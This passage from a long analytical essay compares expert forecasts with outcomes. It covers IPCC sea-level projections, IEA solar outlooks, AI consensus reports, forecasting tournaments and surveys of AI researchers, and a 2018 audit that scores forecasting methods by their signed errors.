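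The need for agreement explains why a panel's range might be too narrow, but not why it would be too low. Suppose five authors give these ranges for sea-level rise this century, in metres: 0.1–0.5, 0.2–0.6, 0.2–0.8, 0.3–1.2 and 0.4–2.0. All five accept only the values between 0.4 and 0.5. If the panel reported that range, it would look confident to readers, although one member thinks two metres is possible. Agreement here cuts off high and low values alike, so the bias towards low estimates has to come from the norms of restraint and the fear of false alarms.

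Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, had already warned that consensus may exclude or downplay extreme possibilities. Oppenheimer told IEEE Spectrum, in *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, that panels tend to leave out whatever their members dispute, though "that's where the big, big changes could be". His best example is the ozone hole. In a passage reprinted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, he and his colleagues explain that most researchers had discounted the chemical reactions that turned out to cause it. A few scientists were worried, but the assessments played down the possibility until other researchers reported the hole.

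### What the 2007 sea-level range left out

In its 2007 summary, the IPCC projected that by the 2090s the sea would be 0.18 to 0.38 metres above its 1980–1999 average in the lowest scenario and 0.26 to 0.59 metres above it in the highest. The IPCC labelled these ranges as "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

An ice sheet loses ice when its surface melts and when its glaciers carry ice into the sea. The panel could calculate surface melting reasonably well, along with the melting of mountain glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater. But its models could not reproduce the faster flow that scientists had recently observed in parts of Greenland and West Antarctica, so the panel assumed that the ice would keep flowing at its average rate for 1993–2003 until the end of the century.

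In a chapter of the full report, the IPCC (2007) considered what would happen if ice flow did not stay constant, as it had assumed. If the recent acceleration was temporary, the sea would rise 0.02 metres less. If the flow increased in step with global temperature, the IPCC estimated that the upper limits would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher. It wrote that it could not say how likely any of these possibilities was. The assumption of constant flow left much more room for error on the high side than on the low side, even though it sounds neutral.

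In this case, the IPCC summary that governments approved was more open about extreme outcomes than the scientists' own draft from October 2006, although critics often blame governments for weakening the summaries. The scientists had already left changes in ice flow out of the numbers in their draft. They wrote that flow growing with temperature would add 10 to 25% to the central estimates, which works out at 3 to 11 centimetres depending on the scenario. The approved version gave the addition as 10 to 20 centimetres, included a new warning that "larger values cannot be excluded", and dropped the central estimates.

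*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to *Science* by Susan Solomon and other IPCC authors, called the criticism by Oppenheimer's group misleading and pointed to the qualifications in the summary. In *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered that "numbers are powerful" and that people were quoting the maximum of 59 centimetres without any qualification. Solomon's group was right about what the summary contained, but a coastal planner who looked only at the table would have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case, though the IPCC had explicitly declined to give one.

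### Why the authors gave no figure

The West Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by three to six metres over centuries or millennia. In 2001 the IPCC expected it to stay stable until 2100 and gave an uncertain upper limit for its more distant future. Then parts of the sheet began to change much faster than the models allowed. Some experts thought the decade's changes were noise, while others thought they were a reason to rethink the ice sheet's future. Neither side could settle the matter with the existing models, because those models had failed to reproduce the changes.

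Brysse and colleagues describe four options the panel had: use the old models with caveats, print several rough estimates side by side, label its range a probable lower bound, or hold the flow roughly constant. The panel chose the last. The rough estimates were too new to have passed peer review, which was a fair reason to leave them out. But calling the range a probable lower bound would have required no new science, and it is hard to see why the panel rejected that option.

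O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, attribute the missing figure partly to the new observations and partly to the way the IPCC chose its writing teams and organised their work. In one of the long extracts that the climatologist Judith Curry reprinted in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), they report that their interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. They also note that other IPCC teams published wide ranges when they disagreed. One team showed the full spread of estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and another gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level.

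This weakens the claim that agreement itself removes the extremes, since all these teams worked under the same institution's rules. The type of uncertainty may matter more. *Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments*, a study of the ozone and ice-sheet cases, found that panels expressed doubt about the values inside a model fairly well but had much more trouble when the model itself might be wrong.

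### Later reports and the sea itself

The table gives the IPCC's range across all its main emissions scenarios, from the lower limit of the lowest scenario to the upper limit of the highest.

| Report | Rise by about 2100 | Treatment of faster ice flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 m | West Antarctica expected to stay stable |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m | Flow held at the rate for 1993–2003 |
| 2013 | 0.28–0.98 m | Included, apart from a possible Antarctic collapse |
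| 2021 | 0.28–1.01 m | Included, with a separate warning that almost 2 m was possible |

The baselines and the meaning of the ranges differ a little, but the 2007 maximum is far below the later ones. Adding the 0.2 metres mentioned in the 2007 report's text raises it to 0.79 metres, which closes about half the gap.

But a later report is only another forecast, and the 2007 projection is for the 2090s. The sea has risen about 11 or 12 centimetres since the baseline period, and in recent years has risen by about 3.8 millimetres a year. If that rate holds, the total by the mid-2090s will be about 38 centimetres, close to the middle of the 2007 range. However, the rate has doubled in thirty years, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. If it keeps increasing at the same pace, the total will be nearly 60 centimetres, about the 2007 maximum.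 The minimum of 18 centimetres looks almost impossible, because the rise would have to slow to about one millimetre a year.

Some of the later alarm may also prove excessive. The IPCC's severe case depends partly on glaciers such as Thwaites in West Antarctica collapsing rapidly. SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024) reported that a Dartmouth-led team modelled Thwaites in detail and found such a collapse highly unlikely this century.

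### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mainly rich countries, has underestimated solar power far more clearly than the IPCC has underestimated sea-level rise. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* sets out scenarios for global energy supply. The table shows three of the report's figures, in gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity.

| Edition | Figure in the outlook | What happened |
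|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW installed in total by 2024 | Reached in January 2015; about 2,200 GW by the end of 2024 |
| 2018 | Additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | More than 600 GW added in 2025 |
| 2025 | Average additions of 540–650 GW a year to 2035 | Not yet known |

The first comparison appears in pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth*, and the 2018 figure in its *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives the actual capacities for 2024 and 2025. The signed error on the 2010 figure is −9 years. By the end of 2024, the world had about twelve times as much solar capacity as the IEA's scenario had shown.

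Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA's modellers repeated the mistake in each edition, raising the starting point to match the latest data and then projecting roughly flat annual installations. The 2025 edition's figures, as reported in TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, follow much the same pattern. Annual installations will level off eventually, but projections that they were about to do so have been wrong for most of two decades.

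Small differences in annual growth rates compounded into these large errors. In *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, Creutzig (2017) reports that the IEA expected solar capacity to grow by 16 to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, but it grew by 38% on average. Over ten years, annual growth of 19% multiplies capacity by 5.7, while 38% multiplies it by 25.

Forecasts of low growth also made solar power look expensive. Creutzig reports that module prices fall by about 23% with each doubling of capacity. The world had about 40 GW in 2010, so reaching 180 GW would have taken 2.2 doublings and cut prices by 43%. Reaching 2,200 GW took 5.8 doublings, enough to cut them by 78%. A modeller who expects few installations will therefore expect high prices, which seem to justify the low forecast. In its 2010 battery estimate, the National Research Council similarly misjudged how far production would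 grow.

The IEA can reply that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its central scenario in 2018 assumed only the policies that governments had already adopted or announced, and another was meant to show the consequences of inaction, according to Carbon Brief's *'Profound shifts' underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook*. Governments did strengthen their support for solar power after many of these scenarios appeared, which excuses part of the error, but not most of it, because scenarios that assumed ambitious policies were also too low. Researchers at LUT University in Finland checked the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar power, according to pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). Creutzig found that Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy,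 also underestimated it.

The Greenpeace result also shows that consensus was not the main cause, because Greenpeace's modellers had no committee to satisfy and no reason to be timid about solar panels. Agency staff write the IEA's outlook, as they did the Office of Technology Assessment's reports, so we can learn little about committees from it. Mohn (2020), in *The gravity of status quo*, argues that the outlook is biased toward fossil fuels, perhaps because of professional conservatism and perhaps because of the interests of the agency's stakeholders. "Least drama" also explains the error poorly, because a forecast of little solar power makes climate change look harder to stop, and so more alarming.

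The IPCC inherited some of the problem. It assesses energy scenarios published by research groups rather than building its own, and Creutzig notes that these groups often use IEA scenarios to calibrate their models. Agreement between the IPCC and the IEA is therefore weak evidence that either is right. In one comparison that fed into an IPCC report, scenarios that kept warming below 2°C had solar panels supplying 5 to 17% of the world's electricity in 2050. Solar panels already supplied between 8 and 9% in 2025. *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change*, the 2017 study on which Creutzig's article draws, criticises the IPCC's fifth assessment for not identifying solar power as strategically important. The panel's own judgement was at fault there, since it could have noticed that solar power kept growing faster than the models projected.

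### Accurate forecasts and false alarms

Several IPCC projections have been close to what was observed. From 1990 onward, the IPCC projected warming of 0.15 to 0.3°C per decade up to 2005, and it put the observed figure at about 0.2°C. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the 1990 report's projections were too high for both temperature and sea level. In 1996 the IPCC projected almost 8 centimetres of sea-level rise over thirty years, and Tulane University reports that the sea rose 9. The IPCC made a larger error on the ice sheets, underestimating their contribution by more than 2 centimetres, so other parts of the projection must have been too high by at least a centimetre.

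By 2013 the IPCC was also projecting sea level region by region, which it had not done in 2007 (Slangen et al., 2022). Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, found that these projections agreed well with satellite measurements over 96% of the ocean's area. They tended to overestimate the rise caused by water and ice moving from land to sea, so the IPCC's understatement of ice loss did not simply continue from one report to the next.

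In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2019) called the evidence for "least drama" "weak tea". He thinks the famous misses reflect scientists' preference for what they can calculate over what they can only describe. He also points out that plenty of scientists have made dramatic predictions that failed. Some forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, and in 2008 another group predicted a spell of global cooling. Critics objected to these predictions because the physics was weak, rather than because the claims were dramatic.

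A fellow climate scientist, signing as Stefan, replied in the comments that such people were exceptions. He argued that scientists who make bold claims risk ridicule, and that writing by consensus favours whatever most of them can accept. Schmidt's failed predictions came from individuals and small groups, so they do not show that panels are free of the bias. They do show a benefit of a panel's caution, since the same scepticism that screens out a correct warning also screens out false ones.

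Caution is also different from bias. A panel that declines to give a number because nobody has a sound method is being cautious. It is biased if outcomes exceed its estimates much more often than they fall short, and showing that requires signed errors from many independent projections. Brysse and colleagues had only a few, from studies whose data overlapped. One of those studies counted ocean warming, melting ice sheets and sea-level rise as separate surprises, although the first two cause the third. Oppenheimer co-wrote the 2007 criticism and the later papers on ice sheets and least drama, so their conclusions are not independent. There is good evidence that the IPCC understated ice loss in 1996 and probably in 2007, but much weaker evidence that it understates climate change in general.

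### From ice sheets to inventions

The IPCC did not know how fast the ice would flow, so it assumed the flow would continue at its recent rate. The IEA's modellers did much the same with solar installations. Both rates had been rising, so assuming they would stay constant meant forecasting that the rise would stop. An official can look for such assumptions in any report, whether on climate or technology, and when committee members disagree about one, can ask for the range of their views.

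The claim that expert panels err toward caution transfers badly to technology. In climate science the dramatic forecast is usually bad news, and the people who make it risk public attack. In technology it is often good news and attracts money to the forecaster's own field. *STAR 21*, written for the US Army, was usually too optimistic even though its committee had to agree on the main text, so scientific restraint does not seem to have made its forecasts cautious.

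Inventions are also harder to forecast than ice. Glaciologists could name the process they had left out of the 2007 range and estimate roughly how much one version of it would add. They could then measure the ice every year and correct the next report. The American experts of 1937 could not have written a similar warning about nuclear fission, because nobody had discovered it yet.

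## Expert panels on AI

Experts have forecast AI in consensus reports and in surveys of individuals. The reports contain few statements that anyone could judge right or wrong, so most of the evidence about experts' accuracy on AI comes from surveys and forecasting panels.

### The agreed reports

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asked its first panel how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), covers eight areas of city life, including transport, health care and employment. Seventeen people signed the report, which contains no dissents. Nanowerk's *Study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* (2016) calls the panel's work a "year-long investigation".

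Congress asked the National Academies for their main report on AI and work in a defence act of January 2021. The committee published it in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who had signed the AI100 report, co-chaired the committee. The report discussed how AI might affect productivity and wages but did not estimate how many jobs AI would create or destroy.

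*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes one forecast to the Academies: that data centres will account for 4.6 to 9.1% of American electricity demand in 2030, across four growth scenarios. The same range appears in a 2024 study by the Electric Power Research Institute, so the Academies' experts were probably repeating it rather than making their own forecast.

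Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, leads the International AI Safety Report, which began with a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. An advisory panel included nominees from 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, but the writers had "full discretion" over the content.

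The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, publishes experts' disagreements rather than a negotiated consensus. The January 2025 edition said that further progress might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. The next edition, a year later, said that progress before 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Both editions reported honestly what experts believed, but no outcome could prove either forecast wrong. A minister deciding which of the three possibilities to plan for would have needed probabilities.

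Drafting time is a serious problem for these reports. Work on the first edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model that reasoned much better than its predecessors, and Bengio had to add a note about it. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, conceded that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". The International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025) came out that October, and another update followed soon afterwards.

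According to Minkara, the United Nations General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and its 40 members began their terms on 12 February 2026. They released the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, less than five months later. According to beSpacific's *UN*, the report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel added that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Both points may be right, but neither includes a date or a measure. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

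| Report | Time taken | Treatment of disagreement | Checkable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI100, 2016 | About a year | One text, no dissents | A few, mostly with vague dates |
| National Academies on work, 2024 | Nearly four years from Congress's request | One consensus text | Hardly any |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | About 14 months from the summit | Competing views in the text | A few, conditional on trends |
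| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | A year, with two updates on the way | Competing views in the text | Mainly scenarios to 2030 |
| United Nations, 2026 | Under five months | One text by 40 co-authors | None in its central warning |

### Five statements scored

The table shows scores for four statements from the AI100 report and one from the first International AI Safety Report. Where the AI100 panel wrote "soon" or "near term", the deadline for scoring is five years, the longest period "soon" can mean in Mullins's lexicon.

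| Statement | Due | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace" (2016) | 2021 | Robotaxis carry passengers in some cities | Too optimistic |
| Deliveries by "flying drones, self-driving trucks, or robots that can get up the stairs" (2016) | 2030 | Drones serve some suburbs, and driverless trucks have run in Texas; stair-climbing robots are rare | Partly realised |
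| "AI will likely replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term" (2016) | 2021 | No large loss of jobs to AI by 2021 | Right |
| Cost will "limit commercial opportunities to narrowly defined applications" for robots (2016) | "Foreseeable future" | Most home robots still only clean floors | Right so far |
| Some models will use "roughly 100x more training compute" than the largest of 2023 (2025) | End of 2026 | Companies seldom publish the figure | Cannot be graded |

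The forecast about transport was the worst of the five. Stone's panel also cited, without objection, another group's prediction that self-driving cars would be "widely adopted by 2020". Murphy and colleagues estimate that Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, was giving about 36,000 paid rides a day in April 2025, or 0.27% of 13.6 million ride-hailing trips. Even a tenfold increase since then would leave robotaxis with less than 3% of ride-hailing, which is a small part of city transport. The signed error is therefore at least +5 years. One signatory, Astro Teller, ran the Alphabet laboratory that was then developing the Waymo car, so the panel had inside knowledge.

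The panel did better on jobs. According to Murphy and colleagues' summary of research up to 2025, AI's overall effect on employment was still small, although companies may have been hiring fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to it. The panel's successful forecast about robots was also its most cautious.

The forecast about training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, has a clear date and number, but it begins "if recent trends continue". That makes it close to arithmetic, because a miss would show only that the trends had changed. The writers were open about this, but an auditor can't give them much credit or blame for the result.

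None of the five concerns the largest change of the decade, the arrival of systems that are trained mainly to predict text but can write essays, computer programs and mathematical proofs. In 2016 the panel described language processing as a maturing technology and expected more research on dialogue, but it did not mention that a single system might do all this. Google researchers published the transformer design behind these systems nine months later. The panel's remit partly excuses the omission, because it had to describe life in a city and neither software nor scientific research was among its eight areas.

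### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was mainly about threats to humanity by 2100, but it included short-range questions that organisers could check within a few years. Between June and October 2022, it collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then with a mixed group of experts and superforecasters. At the end they gave individual forecasts again and did not have to agree.

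By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to each of four AI results that happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
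| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The median superforecaster expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the median expert expected it in 2030, giving signed errors of −10 and −5 years.

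The four misses are weaker evidence than they look because all four results depended on how quickly language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that would have missed all four, so the misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The experts' figures would put the chance of all four results at about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters' at about 1 in 32,000, but only if the results were independent.

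The same people expected too much of climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The experts had expected 60 times as much and the superforecasters 32 times as much. A general reluctance to predict change would not explain why they expected too little of AI and too much of climate technology. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

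The tournament does not settle whether experts or generalists are better at forecasting AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, paid professional forecasters to predict AI test scores a year ahead. They expected the best score on MATH to reach about 13%, but it reached 50%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts underestimated progress in that period even more than the forecasters did. Experts have also underestimated AI progress in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that most biosecurity specialists did not expect AI to match a team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until 2030 or later. AI had already passed that mark in early 2025.

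### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that began in 2025. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, technical staff from AI companies and policy specialists. Most of its questions concern 2030 or 2040, so few of the forecasts can be checked yet.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve another or substantially assist in solving it. The median forecast was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

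OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof is 17 million lines of computer code long. Independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

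One in ten events forecast at 10% should happen, so the outcome alone doesn't refute the forecast. But the experts' written reasons were wrong. Some thought that current AI could not do original mathematics, or that it would need an entirely new design. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. A quarter of the experts had given at least an even chance by 2030, but the median didn't show this.

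Some respondents gave low answers for procedural rather than mathematical reasons. They pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and several thought this made 2027 almost impossible. LEAP's rules require credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution, not an award. If AI only assisted, a panel of five mathematicians judges how much it contributed. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) discusses the Riemann proof. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute will not pay until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. LEAP could therefore still mark the question "no" at the end of 2027, although the event its experts thought unlikely has occurred.

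Forecasters outside the panel were no better at anticipating the result. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 people on a public forecasting site gave a median date of December 2035. Their question was harder because it required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected the Riemann result in 2035.

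### Other forecasts from the panel

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts to forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, based on how long skilled people take, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. About 84% of the increase that experts expected over eight months had occurred in under three weeks.

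The panel has been revising its forecasts upward. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the share of experts who considered a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, the most likely outcome for 2040 rose from 38% to 53% in nine months. Superforecasters moved further, from a lower starting point. However, most participants changed their estimates only slightly, and 11% lowered them substantially.

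LEAP asked its experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, describe AI progress as "rapid", meaning that AI had surpassed the best human workers. The average answer was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. This widely quoted figure is hard to interpret, because an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, should also have answered 23%. The blogger titotal pointed out the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the organisers changed their wording but maintained that their main findings stood. In 2030, an auditor will be able to score the answers as predictions of colleagues' opinions, but not as probabilities of rapid progress.

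### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers at AI Impacts, a forecasting group, have surveyed scientists who publish at leading AI conferences. Their first large survey took place in 2016, the year of the AI100 report, and had 352 respondents. The respondents gave dates for when AI would be able to do specific tasks, so their answers are much easier to check than the Stanford panel's.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | First achieved, approximately | Signed error |
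|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | −3 years |
| Drive a truck better than a person | 2027 | Not yet in general traffic | Not yet due |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | −25 years |

The scientists' predicted dates were slightly too late for essays and far too late for mathematics. Their date for trucks may prove too early, since to meet it, AI would have to be able to drive on all the roads that human drivers use by the end of next year.

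Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the exercise in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch, write a song that listeners would take for a popular musician's, and adapt a large language model without human help. AI could arguably do all three by 2026. The forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 in a similar survey one year earlier, and a shift that large in a single year makes the forecast a poor basis for long-term planning, whether for early or late arrival.

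### Test scores, money and public opinion

Experts have mostly underestimated what AI can do. Their errors about its effects on society are more mixed.

The best comparison is a survey of 421 people around the start of 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a year later. Most respondents had some experience in AI, typically five years or less, so they were not a panel of eminent experts. Half expected machines to surpass human workers at everything by 2030.

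| Measure for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
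| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, and much better than those in the 2022 tournament. The forecasters were looking only a year ahead, they had recent scores to extrapolate, and after three years of surprises people had come to expect fast progress. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the organisers had supplied an out-of-date starting figure. But revenue grew 4.8-fold, and Epoch AI calculates that even from the right starting figure, the tripling that the more optimistic forecasters expected would have produced only about $19 billion.

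The forecasters erred in the opposite direction on public concern, which they expected to more than quadruple. It rose only from about 0.45% to 0.6%. They may have overestimated it because they think about AI so much themselves.

Self-driving cars show why capabilities and their effects can come apart. The median LEAP expert expects driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. Starting from 0.27% in April 2025, their share would have to slightly more than double every year:

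(20 / 0.27)^(1/5.7) ≈ 2.1

That is possible for a young industry, but it has to get permission and build depots in each city. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expected less than 7% by 2027 because of regulation.

His comparison fits cars better than chatbots. A company can sell a language model to anyone with an internet connection, and revenue rose faster than even enthusiasts expected. Japanese surveys showed a similar split, with forecasts about information technology fully realised more often than those about transport. It may therefore be more useful to separate products that spread as software from those that need vehicles, permits or new buildings than to separate technical forecasts from economic ones.

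### Does agreement make the forecasts worse?

The need to reach agreement cannot be the main reason that experts underestimated AI, because experts surveyed individually made the same mistake. The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 answered alone. The tournament participants talked for months, but each gave a separate forecast and had an incentive to be accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, so the participants' low forecasts for AI did not come from a forced compromise.

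Agreement might still have made the committees' reports worse by making them vaguer, and there is some indirect evidence for this. In 2016 the AI100 panel and the surveyed researchers considered the same technology at almost the same time. The researchers gave dates, while the panel mostly wrote "soon" and "near term", much as the 1966 committee on machine translation had done. Vague wording is easier for seventeen people to agree on, but the panel had not set out to produce dated forecasts, so its remit may explain the difference just as well.

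LEAP shows how much disagreement a single agreed range could leave out. Across its questions, 49% of the variation in forecasts comes from each expert's stated uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. If a hypothetical committee published only its typical member's range, the spread, measured as a standard deviation, would be 30% too narrow (√0.49 = 0.7 of the full spread). Bengio's teams avoided this problem by printing the full range of views, though without probabilities.

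Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who signed the AI100 report, was no more accurate when he forecast alone, though he expected driverless transport too late and the panel had expected it too soon. In January 2018 he predicted that a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited part of one large American city, would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo was offering one to the public in San Francisco by 2024, at least eight years before Brooks expected it, with remote staff to advise the cars when they got stuck.

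Nobody appears to have directly tested how requiring AI experts to agree affects the accuracy of their forecasts. Researchers could randomly assign experts to groups, ask some groups to sign a joint forecast and others only to exchange arguments, and score both against events. Participants in the 2022 tournament gave forecasts before and after discussion. Comparing those forecasts would show whether discussion helped, but not how requiring a joint forecast would have changed the results.

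## Committees compared with trend lines, individuals and averaged opinions

A wrong forecast may be the fault of the committee or, as with Ogburn's group and nuclear fission, of the question. To tell which, an auditor needs another answer to the same question, from a trend line, one person working alone or an average of many private opinions. In the largest attempt at such a comparison, her 2018 audit, Mullins found that forecasters who extended a measured trend were right 49% of the time, compared with 17% for experts who gave their opinions, which appears to favor trend lines.

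### Sixteen documents sorted by method

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, chose the sixteen documents, which date from 1964 to 2000 and cover population, farming, energy and the economy as well as technology. None is an NRC report. Mullins and her researchers verified 435 forecasts, then removed twelve whose events occurred more than 23 years from the forecast date. All twelve were failures, so removing them slightly raised the success rates of the methods that had produced them. The table shows results for the rest, leaving out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

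| Method | Forecasts | Inside the window | Realised by the audit | Mean signed error of those realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 38 (49%) | 52 (67%) | +0.6 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 15 (42%) | 25 (69%) | −0.4 years |
| Models | 107 | 41 (38%) | 63 (59%) | −1.4 years |
| Scenarios | 128 | 40 (31%) | 64 (50%) | −0.8 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 10 (17%) | 19 (33%) | −6.3 years |

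Models here are mathematical simulations, often of the world economy. A qualitative trend is a person's judgement of where a development is heading, made without fitting a curve to data.

If trend lines and experts were equally accurate, a gap this wide in favour of trend lines would appear by chance about once in ten thousand tries. But that calculation treats the forecasts as independent, and they were grouped in documents, each with its own authors, subjects and dates. Some methods appear in only one document.

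### The experts were one survey

Nearly all the expert opinion in the audit comes from RAND's 1964 Delphi survey by Gordon and Helmer. Mullins counts it as the only source, although her figures for individual documents suggest that one forecast came from a 2000 National Intelligence Council report. RAND's respondents never had to sign a joint text, so the 17% can't be used to judge consensus reports. Taken at face value, their poor score is evidence against averaging private opinions, the usual remedy for the faults of committees.

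At least eight of the survey's 39 unrealised forecasts concern space exploration. Respondents expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984, along with laboratories in deep space and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. By 2000 they expected people to have landed on Mars and to be mining the Moon for rocket fuel. The Apollo programme's budget was still rising in 1964, so extending the trend would have produced much the same forecasts. Congress then cut the funding, which suggests that the respondents had misjudged politics at least as much as technology.

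### Early on average, late as a whole

The 19 realised forecasts came 6.3 years early on average, which makes the panel look pessimistic. That average leaves out the 39 forecasts that had not come true. All or nearly all of them were due by 2000, and the researchers were generally still looking for the events in 2015 or later, so each was at least fifteen years late. Counting them at fifteen years gives

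(19 × −6.3 + 39 × 15) / 58 ≈ +8 years

as a minimum for the average over the whole set. The median is at least +15. RAND's panel was far too optimistic.

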